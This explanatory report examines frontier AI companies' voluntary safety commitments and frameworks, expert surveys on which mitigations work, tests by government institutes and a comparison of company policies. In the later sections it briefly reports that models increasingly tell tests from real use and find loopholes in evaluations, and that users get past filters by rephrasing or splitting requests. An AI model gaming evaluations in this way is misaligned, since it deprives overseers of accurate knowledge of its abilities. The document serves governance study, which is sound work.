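# AI safety research and companies' voluntary safety measures: how findings reach practice, and whether promises can replace law

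## Who studies AI safety measures and what companies have promised

An AI safety measure is anything a company does to lower a risk from the AI models it builds. Some measures are technical. For example, a chatbot company can run an output filter, a second program that reads each answer before the user sees it and blocks any that explain how to make a nerve agent. Others are organisational, such as a board committee that reviews the company's risks. Research papers often call both kinds "mitigations".

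Most of the debate concerns the frontier AI companies, the few firms that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. The most frequently discussed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023 these companies have taken many safety measures that no law required, and have often promised them in public first. Such a promise is called a voluntary commitment, and keeping it is called adherence. "Compliance" refers only to legal duties, so a company in a country without AI laws can break all its promises and still comply with the law.

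### Who does the research

Company staff see the most, because they test models that nobody outside the company has used. They also write the policies for what happens after a bad result. But they work for the firm that wants to sell the model, which is the usual reason for wanting outside review.

Some AI safety researchers work for governments, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Others work for non-profits such as METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests models for dangerous abilities and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The companies gave METR free access to their models for this work. This reliance on companies is probably unavoidable, but it means an outside evaluator can test a company's models only as long as the company allows it.

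University researchers mostly work from public documents. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues from Brown, Harvard and Stanford turned eight broad promises into 30 indicators, narrow yes-or-no questions such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws. They looked for published proof of each, so a company scored zero on any measure it had taken but not disclosed.

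Studies of AI companies' safety policies belong to AI governance research. Technical safety research looks for ways to make a model refuse harmful requests, tell whether it is deceiving its testers, and stop thieves from copying it. Governance research examines the people and institutions around the model, including who decides on a release, what a company should have to publish, who checks the company, and which rules from older industries carry over. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example. The paper, written at the non-profit SaferAI, grades AI companies' policies against risk-management practice from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

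### How a safety framework works

The policies they marked are safety frameworks, in which a company publishes how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a responsible scaling policy, and OpenAI calls its own a preparedness framework.

Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR helped invent this kind of policy, so it is not neutral, but its comparison quotes the policies at length. The policies change often. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its index, *Published company policies*, has since listed version 3.1.

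Most frameworks share the same basic design. The company picks the kinds of severe harm it will watch for, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each one it sets a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the framework requires a specified response. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer, towards making a known biological or chemical threat. It counts as Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical model, even if it doesn't plan to release it.

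The company then tests the model. A test can easily underrate a model, because one that refuses to answer may still be able to answer, so seven of the twelve companies say they will try to draw out the model's full ability. If the result crosses the threshold, the company is usually required to tighten security around the weights and limit what users can get out of the model, using measures such as filters and monitoring. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Nine of the frameworks also include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

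Stelling and colleagues describe an ideal framework that links two measurements. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of how well the safeguards work must also reach a set level, and if the company cannot achieve that, it pauses. Real frameworks are looser. Microsoft, for example, deliberately uses qualitative thresholds, arguing that the science is too immature for stricter ones.

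Stelling and colleagues could not tell from most of the documents who has the final say on a measure as serious as a pause, or who could veto it.

Suppose a company called Larkfield has trained a new model. Its framework sets a threshold for biology: the model must not raise the scores of people with basic science training by more than 20 percentage points on a laboratory-planning task that stands in for weapons work. Larkfield recruits 80 biology students. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The first group plans 31% of the steps correctly and the second plans 58%. The gap is 27 points, so the model has crossed the threshold.

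Larkfield now has two duties. It must move the weights to its most secure servers at once, because they could be stolen before release. It must also show before release that its filters work. Under the framework, outside specialists who spend two weeks trying to get harmful answers must succeed on no more than 5% of their requests. They succeed on 14%. The head of product points out that a rival released a similar model last month. The safety committee advises in writing against release, and the chief executive, who has the final decision under the framework, delays the release. Six weeks later, Larkfield has retrained the filter and the specialists succeed on 3%. The committee changes its advice, the chief executive approves the release, and Larkfield publishes a summary of the tests.

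Larkfield behaved well, and its framework is firmer than most real ones. But the company chose the 20 points and the 5%, hired the specialists, and wrote the summary. If the chief executive had released the model at 14%, the framework alone would not have given anyone outside the company the power to stop the release.

### What the companies have promised since 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to

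- attack their own models in search of flaws, and have outsiders do so too (red-teaming)
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- guard the weights of unreleased models
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images
- report what their models can and cannot do
- study harms to society, such as discrimination
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

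Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The original July 2023 promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders would have had almost nothing to do. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), widened the scope to any model more powerful than the signatory's own previous best.

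Both the companies and the White House presented the promises as temporary. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The administration created no mechanism to monitor the promises, and Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what the average signatory had promised.

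None of the eight commitments obliges a company to hold a model back. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research institute, noted that companies had promised to red-team their models but had not said how the results would affect a release. Safety frameworks responded to this gap. The first appeared in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its own before the end of the year.

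On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the next promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which made frameworks a general expectation. Sixteen companies from the United States and elsewhere signed, including Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later.

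AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. It would assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it had chosen them, and give examples. It would also name the people responsible and give them resources. It would be open with the public unless this would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and would still share more with trusted bodies such as its home government. In the strongest clause, the company promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no measure can keep the risk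 below the threshold.

Sixteen competing companies signed the commitments, but each sets its own risk threshold, with outside input "as appropriate", and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below it. According to a note to the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the note doesn't specify who would do this. The signatories can also change their approach as the science develops, if they publicly explain why.

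Ten of the original sixteen signatories appear on METR's December 2025 list of companies that have published frameworks. The six missing are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed the latest promise, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with President Trump at the White House. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this one. The accord centres on internal controls, a board committee and an independent audit, in which an outside body examines a company's safety measures and reaches its own judgement. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The signatories wrote that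 in time "it may make sense to codify these steps", meaning to write them into law, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

In early December 2026, the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is still voluntary, and according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

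### From promise to law

Voluntary commitments are at one end of a scale, and binding regulation is at the other. Binding regulation means rules that a public authority or a court can enforce with penalties or orders. Under co-regulation, which lies between the two, companies help write or choose the detailed rules and a public authority enforces them.

| | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What a breach costs |
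|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company, alone or with a government | The company, and any outsider who reads what it publishes or whom it lets in | Reputation |
| Co-regulation | A public authority sets the duty; companies help to fill in the detail | A public authority, often working from the company's own documents | Fines or orders |
| Binding regulation | A legislature or regulator | A public authority or a court | Fines or orders |

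Real arrangements do not always fit one row. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it, but lets them decide much of the content. That law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both belong near the middle of the scale. An arrangement can also change in one column but not another. If the auditors turn out to be independent, the accord of September 2026 will change who checks compliance but not the consequences of a breach.

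A damaged reputation hurts a firm that has to recruit scarce researchers and win over regulators, but nobody has measured well how much. Wang and colleagues, who are mostly critical of voluntary measures, grant that these measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different laws. They also warn that signing a commitment can give the impression of action when nothing has changed.

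People who welcomed the Seoul commitments already disagreed about their purpose. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, as saying that the commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". It also quotes Tom Lue of Google DeepMind, who spoke of establishing best practices among developers and did not mention law. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien had asked whether such commitments would turn out to be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

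Two questions are central to this subject. The first, and more practical, is how researchers' findings about which safety measures work get into company practice. It comes first because a promise is worth little if it commits a company to the wrong measure. The second is whether promises can replace law, or at least prepare the way for it.

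## Judging which safety measures work

A frontier AI company can choose among dozens of safety measures, and the evidence for them varies greatly in quality. For an output filter, the evidence might take any of these forms, ordered roughly from weak to strong: specialists recommend it, similar screening works in a different industry, testers attacked a filtered model and mostly failed, or misuse fell after a company switched its filter on.

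### What each kind of evidence can show

Expert opinion is quick to collect and can cover measures that nobody has tried. But people become good judges by finding out whether they were right, and experts in AI safety rarely can. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, while nobody yet knows whether a board risk committee has prevented an AI catastrophe. Expert surveys show what informed people believe, which is useful for deciding what to test first.

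A safety measure's success in another industry is evidence for it, but the reasons it worked there may not apply to AI. Airlines, for example, report near misses as well as crashes, and other airlines learn from the reports. Thousands of similar aircraft fly for decades, so one airline's near miss is a useful warning to others, whereas an AI company may replace its model within months. The law may also have helped aviation, and an AI company can't reproduce that help by copying only the reporting. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, point out that other safety-critical industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible firms act, and that AI has little of this so far.

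A controlled test changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. Developers can train a model with and without a safety measure and compare the two, or have people attack a model with its filter on and then off. This is the best way to separate a measure's effect from that of other changes made at the same time, but the results may not hold outside the test. Hired attackers may be less patient than real ones, and a planning exercise may be a poor substitute for weapons work.

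Technical measures are also far easier to test than organisational ones. Researchers can briefly switch off a filter, but they cannot run a company through the same five years twice, once with a risk committee and once without. This is partly why there is little evidence for risk committees, and the lack of evidence does not show that they fail.

Records from real use rank highest because they concern the harm itself, such as frauds, break-ins and accounts that a company closed for misuse. But companies usually change several things at once, so a fall in misuse after a new filter may have another cause. Rare disasters also leave almost no record, so their absence rules out only very high risks. Suppose a company has released 20 models behind the same safeguards, and none has contributed to a mass-casualty attack. If the chance of such an attack were 14% per release, a clean run of 20 would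 still happen about one time in twenty.

All this assumes equal care. A good survey can be worth more than a test that a company designed to pass.

### Two expert surveys from 2023 and 2024

Much of the case for particular measures still rests on two surveys from before 2025. In one, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) Of the 92 people invited, 51 answered. For the average practice, 85.2% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly that the leading companies should adopt it, and 4.6% disagreed.

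Seven practices each had the agreement of all but one person in the group (98%), including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits and red-teaming. Even the least popular practice, notifying rival companies, had about three times as many supporters as opponents.

Such broad agreement helps identify accepted practices but is little help in choosing among them. Respondents rated whether companies *should* adopt these practices, and a person can agree that they should without believing that the practices work well. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes to give about 45 ratings each, or roughly 15 seconds per rating.

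Company staff agreed more strongly with the practices on average than academics or people from civil society did, possibly because some staff were endorsing their employers' own policies. Schuett and colleagues took many of the practices from what the companies already did or planned to do.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked a more useful question. They listed 27 measures and asked 76 experts whether each one would effectively reduce each of four risks named in the European Union's AI Act:

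- disruption of critical sectors such as power or digital networks
- harm to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- harmful bias and discrimination.

Each expert also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together. The researchers used both sets of answers to identify eight priority measures. More than 40% of the experts put each of these in their top ten, and more than half agreed that it would reduce each of the four risks.

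| Priority measure | What it involves | Agreed it would reduce the risk (lowest to highest of four risks) | Thought it technically feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | The company tells governments or other relevant bodies about harms, near misses and security threats | 70–91% | 98% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | The company examines likely misuse and dangerous capabilities before release | 70–86% | 99% |
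| Whistleblower protections | Staff can report concerns without retaliation or gagging agreements | 66–75% | 99% |
| External assessment of testing | Outsiders check how the company tests for dangerous capabilities | 63–83% | 97% |
| Third-party model audits before deployment | Outsiders with enough technical access judge whether the model is safe | 62–87% | 98% |
| Risk-focused governance | Board risk committee, chief risk officer, internal audit team and similar | 59–79% | 99% |
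| Input and output filtering | The company watches for dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% | 98% |
| Intolerable-risk thresholds | A third party sets red lines, and a breach halts development or deployment at once | 51–78% | 97% |

Many respondents defended incident reporting by pointing to aviation, so part of this expert opinion rests on an analogy with another industry. The listed measures were also likely to win approval, because Uuk and colleagues chose them partly on the grounds that experts had recommended them before or that they matched standard risk management. One of their main sources was the earlier survey by Schuett and colleagues. They did not include any measures that they expected to fail, although doing so would have shown how readily respondents approved measures in general.

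### How far the numbers reach

Uuk and colleagues chose 303 people for their publications, their positions or a colleague's recommendation, and invited them by email and social media to take a survey. Of these, 76 (25%) completed it. Another 29 started but did not finish, perhaps because the survey was long and went out in August.

Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, so the results include very few of the people who would have to run these measures. About one in nine of the roughly 52 industry experts on the target list took part, compared with more than one in four of the academics and the non-profit staff.

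Next, take the lowest figure for third-party audits, 62%, which is 47 people. If the 76 were a random sample, the usual margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 76) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points either way. Support among such experts in general could then be anywhere from 51% to 73%. Most of the gaps between the eight measures are smaller than that, so the order of the table deserves little weight.

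The sample was not random either, and the formula cannot correct for the people who did not respond. Support among the 303 would be 16% if all 227 of them had opposed audits and 90% if all had supported them. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey cannot narrow the range.

The feasibility results are weaker than they look. At least 91% of respondents counted as thinking each of the 27 measures feasible, but the researchers included anyone who did not choose "not feasible". The researchers also asked only whether the science was mature enough, leaving out money and staff. The most doubted measures were identity checks on customers (9% thought them infeasible), "unlearning", or training a model to lose specific dangerous knowledge (8%), and sharing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough (7%).

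Only 24 people commented on feasibility, and their remarks showed more doubt than the percentages did. Some questioned whether anyone can forecast a model's abilities before training it. Others worried that a company's own risk assessment would lean towards release. The published list describes safety cases in exactly the same words as a different measure, transparent governance structures. If respondents saw that wording, the score for safety cases means very little.

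The most important limit is that respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that the company carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This was a sensible way to make them think about the measure itself, and the paper was meant to inform the rules under the AI Act. But a voluntary commitment comes with none of these conditions. Several respondents complained that the assumptions were too large, and the researchers concede that the ratings may be too optimistic.

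Whether the law requires a safety measure matters more for some measures than for others. A filter blocks the same request either way, although a company can loosen a voluntary filter without telling anyone. A voluntary audit differs more from a required one, because the company picks the auditor, decides how much access to give, and may be free to ignore the result. A voluntary promise not to punish whistleblowers is weakest after an employee falls out with the employer, which is when the employee most needs it.

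Companies have hardly adopted intolerable-risk thresholds in the form the survey describes, in which a standards body or regulator sets the red line. In most of the safety frameworks that companies publish, the company sets its own line. That is a different measure, so the 51–78% agreement does not apply to it.

The figures also do not show that the experts favored adopting any of the measures, because respondents were not weighing costs. An expert could agree that a measure would reduce a risk and still think it too expensive.

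A newer and larger study does not fill the gap. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts in a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks, first assuming that nobody adds new measures, and then assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

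The experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years fell when they assumed reasonable efforts to reduce the risk. It fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts therefore expected these efforts to remove nearly half of the risk but still leave a lot of it.

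The researchers deliberately kept their description of the safety efforts short and did not say which ones they meant. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The result supports the general view that safety measures help, but it does not show whether a company should put additional money into filters or auditors.

### What tests have found since

The measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern technical safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review commissioned by governments and guided by more than 100 experts. It describes filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but some attacks still get through. Users can sometimes obtain a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

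How well a safeguard appears to work depends heavily on how testers count successful attacks. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) looked at attacks that use specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards. According to the developers' own figures, the success rate fell across models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

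If each attack on a model had the same independent chance of success, a 50% chance that at least one of ten attacks succeeds would mean about a 7% chance for a single attack. A company could therefore report that its model resists 93% of attacks, while a critic could use the same test to report that attackers who get ten attempts succeed half the time.

The same arithmetic applies to Larkfield, the invented company whose retrained filter let through 3% of the specialists' requests. If tries were independent, an attacker would get at least one request through about 26% of the time with ten tries and about 78% of the time with fifty. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, which raises their chance of success, but some requests may stay blocked however often someone repeats them, which would lower it. Test results should therefore include the number of tries.

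Because safeguards miss some attacks, developers use several at once, a strategy called defence in depth. A company might train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if both layers miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Testing each layer separately doesn't show which is the case, so testers have to attack all the layers together.

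Testing has also corrected the surveys on at least one point, the feasibility of unlearning. In a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, only 8% of respondents marked unlearning as infeasible. The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues cites research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples brought the suppressed knowledge back. This supports the minority's doubts, at least for models that outsiders can retrain.

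According to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, models now more often tell tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Three of the eight priority measures (risk assessments, audits and external checks on testing) rely heavily on tests before release. The experts rated these measures when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were leading models, and their scores for risk assessments and audits may now be too high. If anything, there is now more reason for outsiders to check how a company tests its models.

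### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes have begun to publish their own tests, which removes one conflict of interest. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on a benchmark in which a model is given a software flaw and must build a working attack from it.

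Kimi K3 succeeded on 32% of the benchmark and GLM-5.2 on 24%, according to TechInformed. The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks.

A capability test measures what a model can do, so the institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. A safeguard test instead measures what a model will do for a stranger when its protections are on. Readers who treat the American models' capability scores as a measure of what customers can get from those models will overestimate the danger. A low capability score also doesn't show how well the safeguards work.

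### A measure with a before and after: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has a safety measure with a published comparison, which is unusual. The model, released in October 2026, is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. Users can therefore remove filters and escape account monitoring, so those measures are of little use and the remaining option is to change what the model knows.

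According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability grew steadily with further training, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage, where the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

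Moonshot then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

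The same figures can make the measure look strong or weak. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed less than ten of the roughly 57 percentage points that the model would otherwise have gained over its predecessor, or about a sixth.

One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues cites evidence that filtering the initial training data protects open-weight models more robustly than unlearning does, and that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. The modest result for hacking is therefore weak evidence of how well removing data would work for biology, where it may work better.

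The comparison has real strengths as evidence. Moonshot made one change, measured its effect, and published a result that many companies would have found embarrassing. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. He also notes that outsiders cannot check Moonshot's. Anyone can test the released model, but only Moonshot has the version without the cuts. The change also removed two kinds of material together, so nobody can tell from these figures which removal caused the effect.

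In December 2026 the UK institute published its own test of the released model, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026). Kimi broke into simulated company networks about as well as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026 that is available only under restrictions. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the result may not hold against a well-guarded company.

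This is consistent with Moonshot's figures, since a safety measure can have a real effect and still leave a dangerous product. The company measured how much the cuts changed, while the institute measured how much ability was left.

Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that pushed hacking ability beyond what the best closed models had already reached, and it argued that defenders benefit from open access too. Tests can't settle whether that aim is good enough, because the answer depends on values. For someone who worries about the absolute level of danger, the 81% matters more than the drop from 90.5%.

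### The missing records

Evidence from real use remains the scarcest. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2026 report that it is still unclear how far the emerging risks can be reduced outside the laboratory and how well safeguards hold up across different users. Developers hold most of the relevant data and differ widely in how much they share.

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. This is good evidence that test results can change what a company does. It is unknown whether the protections prevented anything. The absence of an attack could mean that the safeguards worked, that few people tried, or that those who tried lacked the necessary laboratory skills or materials.

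Safety measures are easier to evaluate for less extreme harms, such as fraud and hacking, because these happen often enough to count. A company could introduce a filter in some regions a month before others and compare the rates of misuse. But when reporting becomes easier, the number of reports rises even if the harm does not, so a company with a good reporting system can look more dangerous than one that does not track incidents. Besides scoring highly in the survey, incident reporting is the only measure on the list that would produce evidence about the others.

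### Questions to ask of a claim

Suppose Larkfield announces that a new filter blocks 99% of dangerous biology requests. A careful reader would need to know more before believing that the filter makes the model safer.

- Which risk does it lower, and from whom? A filter that stops curious teenagers may do nothing about a trained biologist who knows how to phrase a question innocently.
- Compared with what? If the old filter blocked 98.5%, the new one lets through a third fewer requests. If the model already refused 99% by itself, the filter may have added nothing.
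- How many requests did the testers make, and how many tries did each attacker get? Two failures in 200 requests are compatible with a true failure rate above 3%. Even at exactly 1%, fifty independent tries would succeed about 40% of the time.
- Who did the attacking, and did they want to win? Employees who replay last year's attacks will find fewer holes than outsiders who study the new filter and earn a bonus for each success.
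- Can anyone else repeat the test? An outsider needs access to the model with and without the filter. If the exact requests are too dangerous to publish, a government institute could still hold them.
- What does the filter cost? If it also blocks one in ten honest questions from medical students, Larkfield will come under pressure to loosen it, and the 99% will not last.
- What has to stay true for the result to hold? A new model, a cheaper version of the filter or a decision to publish the weights can each make the test out of date. If the claim rests on experts who assumed a competent regulator, the reader should check whether there is one.
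- How much danger is left, and who decided that this was acceptable? Larkfield's 99% describes the filter. The decision to release also depends on what a person could do with the remaining 1%.

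## Comparing research recommendations with company practice

Before urging a company to adopt a safety measure, a researcher should check whether the company already uses it. Often the company has adopted only part of it. For example, it may let outsiders test its models but decide when and how they do so, or appoint a risk officer who has no power to stop a release. The researcher can then ask for just the missing part.

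### How to make the comparison

A recommendation such as whistleblower protection, one of the eight measures that did best in the 2024 expert survey, is too broad to check directly against a company's documents. It first has to be split into narrower questions. The description by Uuk and colleagues suggests three: whether staff can report a concern anonymously, whether the company promises not to punish them, and whether their contracts leave them free to speak in public.

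The next step is to find the companies' documents. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* indexes published safety frameworks and is a good place to start, but companies also describe their safety measures in the reports they publish with new models (often called system cards), their security and whistleblowing policies, and the documents they write for regulators. IBM, for example, has no safety framework for severe risks, but it has published a summary of how it governs AI.

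Each document in a comparison needs a date and a version number. METR lists five versions of Anthropic's policy between February and July 2026, so a comparison made in January was out of date by the summer.

The researcher then copies the company's exact words next to each question, because paraphrasing can easily change "may" to "will". Anthropic answers all three questions in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It promises that staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, that it will protect them from retaliation, and that it will not use contracts that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

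OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, has no section on whistleblowing. A comparison should record this as "not found in this document", since the policy may be elsewhere. OpenAI's older framework did mention a whistleblowing policy, although Stelling and colleagues found no promise there against retaliation.

Four labels cover most of the entries:

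- a firm promise, such as Anthropic's to keep a senior employee in charge of its policy
- a promise with a way out, such as OpenAI's statement that it "may solicit" advice from outside experts
- a practice that the company reports but does not promise to continue
- nothing found.

A second person should label the same quotations independently. People disagree about how firm a phrase like "as appropriate" is, and it is better to discover this before publishing the results.

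### Where documents and conduct differ

A comparison like this covers what companies have written down, and they may do more than that or less.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and tightened security in its research systems, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It planned to revise its framework afterwards, so anyone who read only the framework that month would have missed the changes. The company also disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools, a gap that outsiders could hardly have found by reading its policies.

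xAI did less than it had written. According to Stelling and colleagues, it released its Grok 4 model without a model report, despite a promise in its framework to share test results.

Some facts about company practice are hard to establish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still has the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says it still exists. OpenAI's 2026 framework lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who can propose changes to it, but the title does not show how many people assess these risks.

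When a company's documents don't mention a recommended practice, it is best to ask the company about it. Publishing the gap as proof of neglect without asking risks an embarrassing correction.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

The most detailed comparison of frameworks is the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, first published in December 2025 and later revised. They assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, making 780 judgements. For each one they published a score, the company's words, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check the scores.

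A criterion that the company does not mention scores 0%. Partial coverage with few details scores 25%, and thorough coverage with minor gaps scores 75%. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important, but weighted the four areas of risk management equally in the overall score. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores.

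Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored well above G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%.

| Area | What it covers | Median | Highest company score | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and working out how they could lead to harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
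| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and setting thresholds to match | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and continued monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

A score of 18% measures how fully and firmly a company describes the precautions it should take, not what share of them it takes. A company could score well for having a threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model passes. It could also score well for promising an audit and then hire an incompetent auditor. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect either problem.

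The study also leaves out companies that had not yet published a framework, including six signatories of the Seoul commitments. If each of those six counted as 0%, the median would fall from 18% to 13.5%.

Company rankings depend on the evidence used. An earlier edition of SaferAI's ranking covered everything a company had made public, but this one covers only frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and could gain an advantage from volume alone. Meta finishes one point ahead of Google DeepMind in this edition. Meta's framework describes specific threats in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers other evidence, such as safety research, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, so neither ranking is a good guide to which company is safer.

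### What companies could copy from one another

Stelling and colleagues call the 54% in the table the "peer ceiling". They calculated it by taking the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and combining those scores as if they belonged to a single company. An invented example with three companies and three equally weighted criteria shows how this works.

| | Has a risk officer | Looks for unknown risks | Pays for an outside audit | Overall |
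|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 75% | 0% | 10% | 28% |
| Moorgate | 0% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Tessel | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 10% | 50% | 45% |

No company scores 45%, but Larkfield could reach that score by copying Moorgate's audit and its search for unknown risks. Larkfield would find it hard to argue that these practices are impossible, because a competitor has already promised them. The best company scores only 10% for unknown risks, however, so someone has to invent a better practice before any company can score higher on that criterion.

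The actual figures for governance are a ceiling of 75% and a median of 20%. The researchers suggest that this gap is mainly a failure to adopt practices that already exist. Banks, for example, have long had risk committees and internal auditors. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, possibly because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks.

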